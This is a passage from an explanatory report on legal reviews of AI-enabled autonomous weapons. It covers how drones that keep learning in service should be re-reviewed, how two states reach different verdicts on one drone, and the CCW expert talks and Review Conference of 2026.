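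The army could instead collect recordings from all 200 drones, have engineers retrain the software at home and send every drone the same frozen release. Each release would need one review, which would take two team-days at the same rate. Even if reviewers spent fifty times as long on a monthly release, the work would take 100 team-days, a quarter of what separate learning requires. However, no drone would adapt between releases, and any error the reviewers missed would reach all 200 drones at once.

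Shared releases also leave better records. Pump Court Chambers, a barristers' chambers that offers advice to arms developers, says a state can repeat its review quickly if the developer can show exactly what changed between one release and the next. The chambers is partly promoting its own services, but the point is sound. If 200 drones had each learned separately, the developer would need 200 such records.

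### Retraining within hours

Reviewing every release is manageable if releases are monthly, but an army at war may want to release updates much more often. McKee and Colclough write for the Lieber Institute that armies should be able to update weapons in the field, "sometimes in hours, not weeks or months", to counter tricks such as the tyres on tanks in the symposium scenario. They point to Ukraine, where each side quickly responds to the other's innovations.

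Whether the retrained software needs a new review depends on the test. It probably does under the ICRC's test, because the update changes how the weapon selects targets. Under the US Army's rule or Buchan's, one could argue that it does not, because the weapon's job is still to attack tanks and the update only restores its ability to do so. McKee and Colclough want the Army to define substantial modification more strictly, and in particular to consider at what point retraining a system on new enemy tactics requires a new review.

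The argument that nothing material has changed holds only if the retraining worked as intended. Software trained on many hurriedly taken pictures of tanks covered in tyres may learn that tyres indicate a tank. Farmers often weigh down the covers on their silage with old tyres, so the update could restore the weapon's ability to find tanks and also lead it to attack farmyards. To detect this, testers need pictures of tyres without tanks. A computer can process thousands of pictures in minutes, but somebody must first collect pictures that resemble the front and think of including farms.

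McKee and Colclough consider the Army's centralised process a "single point of failure" and propose three changes. The first is to let legal advisers in the units conduct preliminary reviews, with final approval passing up the chain of Army lawyers as the weapon matures. The second is to delegate some kinds of review to commanders and legal staff in the theatre of war. For instance, headquarters might review the basic system and leave modifications to the theatre. The third is to set up a review board at headquarters that could fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to screen and prioritise them.

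Delegating the decision to a unit's legal adviser would save time, but the adviser works every day with the commander who urgently wants the weapon back in use. Sending the final decision up the legal chain offers some protection, though perhaps only after troops have used the weapon based on a preliminary opinion. A headquarters board would be more independent, but if its screening software wrongly marked a dangerous update as routine, the lawyers might review it too late or too briefly.

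Expertise is a further problem. Buchan accepts that battlefield commanders can conduct Article 36 reviews with their legal advisers, but he doubts that they will have the technical knowledge to review AI or be able to consult the right experts. Where the law itself is complex, he thinks that only teams of specialists away from the front may be able to conduct accurate reviews. Vestner and Borgesano are more favourable to reviews in the field. In the Lieber Institute article, they note that Germany reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning, which they consider a useful model for AI. But cyber tools are generally tailored to a specific operation or target, so the lawyer can see most of what the tool will do, whereas an update to target recognition might go to every drone on the front.

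McKee and Colclough's most promising idea is for headquarters to review the basic system and the theatre to review modifications, provided that headquarters also decides in advance which modifications the theatre may approve. Headquarters could allow engineers to add new pictures of an already approved type of target, and specify the tests that each new version must pass. For example, the new version might have to leave alone everything in the old test set that the previous version correctly left alone. The theatre's lawyers would then only have to check that the update was of a permitted kind and had passed the tests, and would send anything else to headquarters.

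If the update fails, the troops have to wait, and in the meantime their drones overlook tanks. This is a military problem but does not directly endanger civilians, whereas a hasty update might. Waiting could still lead to civilian deaths if commanders used less precise artillery against the tanks instead.

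## Whether national reviews can replace international rules

Even when headquarters reviews every update carefully, its lawyers apply their own government's reading of the law, which may differ from another government's. Some governments hold that existing law is sufficient if each state applies it properly. The ICRC considers reviews essential but also wants a treaty. A more sceptical view is that states' focus on reviews delays such a treaty.

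### One drone and two reviews

Suppose states A and B are thinking of buying the same drone. It circles over a rural area for two hours and attacks lorries that supply enemy troops. Many of these are civilian lorries that the enemy has requisitioned. After each sortie, the drone adjusts its model of what a supply lorry looks like. In trials, it wrongly attacks 8 out of 1,000 lorries that have no military use. Trained pilots who study the same video wrongly pick out 12.

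A's lawyers approve the drone because it does better than the pilots, and they require a new review every month. B's lawyers accept the trial results but refuse the drone, because they read the ban on indiscriminate weapons as the ICRC does and nobody can predict what the drone will identify as a supply lorry three weeks into a campaign. Both teams are competent and honest, and Article 36 lets each reach its own conclusion.

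### States that consider existing law sufficient

In September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference, Russia said that IHL already applies fully to weapons with AI. It saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or bans, and it wanted each state to decide how people should control such weapons. This account comes from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

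The United States argued for a non-binding document in a working paper of 4 November, as summarised in the Japanese newspaper article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). States could revise such a document as technology and military practice change, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

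Russia and the United States claim that existing law is sufficient and that states can apply it nationally, with reviews as one of the means. Neither claims that reviews alone are enough. Russia did not mention reviews in its statement to the September meeting, where the United States said that experts still had to work out when and how states should review modified weapons.

On this view, neither state's review of the drone has failed. A and B each applied the law in good faith and disagreed, as two commanders might about proportionality. But a farmer with a lorry is safer near B's army than near A's, although the same law binds both. No outside body can tell A that it is wrong, and because states keep most reviews secret, B may never learn why A approved the drone.

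The American argument about civilians also depends on how much A uses the drone. Suppose A's pilots check 1,000 harmless lorries a month and wrongly attack 12. If drones are cheap enough for A to check 10,000, the drones will wrongly attack about 80, even though they make fewer mistakes per lorry. They will also destroy many more real supply lorries, so the higher total does not make the drone unlawful. But A's lawyers compared only the error rates, and Article 36 leaves open whether they should have considered the total.

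Non-binding guidance could still help. States A and B might agree to test such drones on the same set of videos, including farm traffic at dusk, and to revise the set every year. States could hardly revise a treaty that often. The shared tests would give both states better evidence, but A could still treat 0.8% as a pass and B could treat it as a failure.

### The ICRC's case for common limits

The ICRC agrees that existing law already restricts autonomous weapons severely. In its position paper, first published in October 2025, it argues that a rigorous review should produce many of the limits it wants in a treaty. But it says reviews are not a substitute for international limits, because existing IHL leaves some humanitarian, legal and ethical questions about these weapons unanswered and states disagree about what IHL requires.

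There is good evidence of that disagreement. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March 2026 the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. At the GGE's next session, states discussed measures such as limiting a weapon's area and duration and ensuring that someone can switch it off. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC insisted that all of these measures are required. Canada replied that they are not existing obligations and do not all have to be met together. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout an operation, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond. A Canadian reviewer would therefore start from different requirements than a reviewer who follows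 the ICRC.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For all others, it would limit the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the number of engagements. It would allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and require effective human supervision as far as feasible.

The ban on unpredictable weapons might not end the dispute over the drone. Under the ICRC's proposal, users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". A could argue that an error rate of 0.8%, rechecked every month, meets this standard, and B could disagree. The dispute would then continue over the new wording, unless the treaty also specified how to measure predictability or banned weapons from learning new targets in service.

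The ICRC's proposed limit on targets would settle the matter, because it would confine autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. A requisitioned lorry is a military objective only because of how the enemy uses it, so A's lawyers would have to refuse the drone as well. A treaty would do most to make reviews consistent where its rules concern facts that two reviewers can check and agree on. The drawback is that this limit would forbid the drone even if A could show that it harmed fewer civilians than the pilots did.

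A treaty would also have no effect on the drone if A did not join. The ICRC finds earlier treaties encouraging. States restricted landmines in 1980 and 1996, and most of them banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. States also banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. But the ICRC concedes that military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do. 日本時事新聞 similarly argues that if North Korea, Russia, China and the United States stayed outside a protocol on autonomous weapons, the protocol would bind Japan but not the armies around it.

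If state A did join the treaty, its own reviewers would put it into effect. Since a review covers all the international law that binds the state, they could apply the new limits without waiting for an international inspectorate. That is a reason to improve reviews now, whatever happens to the treaty.

According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, a new SIPRI report examines how states are changing their procurement to adopt military AI faster, and recommends that they use those changes to implement their legal obligations. A state could, for example, require in the purchase contract that the manufacturer hand over its test videos and a record of every software change. The state's lawyers would then have better evidence, though they would still have to choose a standard to judge it against.

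### Whether work on reviews delays a treaty

Supporters of a treaty have reason to be impatient. Austria told the September preparatory meeting that, after ten years of intense discussions, another mandate only to discuss would not resolve the outstanding issues. Panama suggested that the GGE should meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat itself. Both were complaining about discussion in general, and neither blamed legal reviews.

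Reviews could nevertheless become a reason to prolong the talks. The United States said that the GGE needed more time to discuss the review of modified weapons, and that further work would almost certainly take several years. If A fields its drone while experts are still discussing how often to review it, the delay puts civilians at risk.

France's position suggests that the delay is avoidable. It too listed reviews of modified systems among the topics that needed more work, but it was willing to negotiate an instrument in the meantime. There is also little sign that a treaty would come sooner if states stopped discussing reviews. Russia sees no need for any new restrictions, and agreement on how to review a modified drone would not change its mind.

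### How the draft text treated learning and review

States have long agreed in general terms that reviews matter. The ICRC points out that one of the guiding principles they affirmed in 2019 concerns legal reviews. They found it harder to agree on what to do when a weapon changes. From 2024 to 2026 the GGE worked from a rolling text, the chair's successive drafts of elements for a possible instrument. The version of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained three relevant provisions. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) Under them, states should:

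- ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning";
- conduct legal reviews when they study, develop, acquire or adopt such a system;
- review any modification that has a significant impact on how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

The first provision might not have stopped A's drone from learning. The draft did not define mission parameters, but if they are the type of target, the area and the duration, the drone could completely change what it identifies as a supply lorry and stay within all three. It would still be attacking what it identified as supply lorries, in the same valley, for two hours. The provision on modifications would have covered this change because it applied to how a system identifies targets.

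*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 some observers from outside the convention's membership were uneasy about the word "significantly", and a few objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training when it should require them. In March, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded delegates that Article 36 already makes reviews an obligation. The draft had listed reviews among the things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations", which was odd wording for parties to the Protocol but suited states outside it.

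The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September 2026, the day before the session ended. According to a United Nations transcript, he told delegates that he now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. But "material" is hardly clearer than "substantially" when a weapon changes gradually.

The chair also removed a paragraph on weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Under the December version, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing or acquiring such weapons, which is roughly what a state does when it acts on an unfavourable review. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the paragraph's removal.

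The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The paragraph on ordinary legal reviews seems to have stayed in the text, with stronger wording. In a United Nations transcript from a few hours before the adoption, Türkiye listed it among the paragraphs that used "must". Türkiye then said that each "must" reflected only existing obligations and applied to each state only as far as that state was already bound. On this reading, the paragraph repeats Article 36 for parties to the Protocol and adds nothing for Türkiye, which is not a party.

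States dropped the provision on modified weapons from the report, which is why the United States and France both raised the subject at the preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations transcript, France also said the report lacked limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Türkiye had still been interpreting a paragraph on mission parameters hours before the report's adoption, so states either removed that paragraph that evening or kept a version that France did not regard as a limit. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

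The ICRC also had a setback on predictability. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, urged states to keep a requirement that a system's targeting functions be adequately predictable and reliable. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC later said the GGE had only managed to confirm general principles of IHL. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not make it into the final text.

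The adopted report contains measures that a reviewer could use. It advises states to suitably limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, make it possible to deactivate the weapon where feasible, and guard against bias in data and AI models. A's lawyers could follow all of this and still approve the drone. States could not agree on the parts that dealt directly with a weapon that changes after its review.

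### The Review Conference of November 2026

Many states still thought the report was a good enough basis for starting negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how that group grew from 42 states to more than 70 in a year. On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

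The General Assembly can decide by majority, but the CCW works by consensus, so these numbers could not settle the matter when its parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. They had three main proposals to consider. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the most ambitious, from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower timetable, described in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States made the third proposal.

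| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference endorsed the September elements and extended the GGE's work to 2028. Under the final document (posted as adopted by the UN's disarmament office and described by 日本時事新聞), the GGE is to draw up an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature". The mandate does not use the word "negotiate", but it goes further than the previous one, which only required the GGE to formulate elements. The GGE must also recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol, but a single state can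 block that recommendation. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

The new mandate also covers measures to help states implement IHL. The experts can therefore return to the review of modified weapons before anyone decides whether the instrument will be binding. Both the United States and France want to pursue this topic. The experts' next session begins on 1 March 2027.
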